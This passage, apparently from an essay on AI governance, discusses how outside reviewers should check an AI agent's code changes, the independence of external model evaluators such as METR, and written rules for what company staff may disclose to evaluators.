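A reviewer from another team has less reason to protect the schedule or the author's feelings, and is less used to the agent's habits in that code. But adding a person doesn't by itself add evidence. In one of Skitka's simulator experiments, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. An outside reviewer who starts from the agent's summary and test results may likewise add little new evidence. They should start from the requirements and write a few tests of their own. This is slow for someone new to the code, so it suits a few important changes, such as those to the software that evaluates new models.

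### Evaluators outside the company

Colleagues from another team still work for the company that wants to release the product. Outside evaluators such as METR have their own methods and employers, so they can supply independent evidence and may find it easier to object to a release. They need access to the model and the people who know it, and freedom to publish what they find. The company usually controls that access, which gives it influence even over evaluators it doesn't pay.

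Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. A company has legitimate reasons to restrict sensitive information, including from people who work on safety, and an employee can break such a rule with good intentions. But if a company punishes someone over contact with an evaluator, other employees may become more cautious, even if the punishment was justified, because they can't tell exactly what conduct broke the rule.

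Clear rules would reduce this problem with few drawbacks. Before an evaluation starts, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing what staff may disclose, which channels they should use and who decides doubtful cases. The evaluator could also have the right to question staff without a manager present and to report publicly if the company refuses access. Such rules would also protect confidential information, because employees would no longer have to guess what they may disclose.
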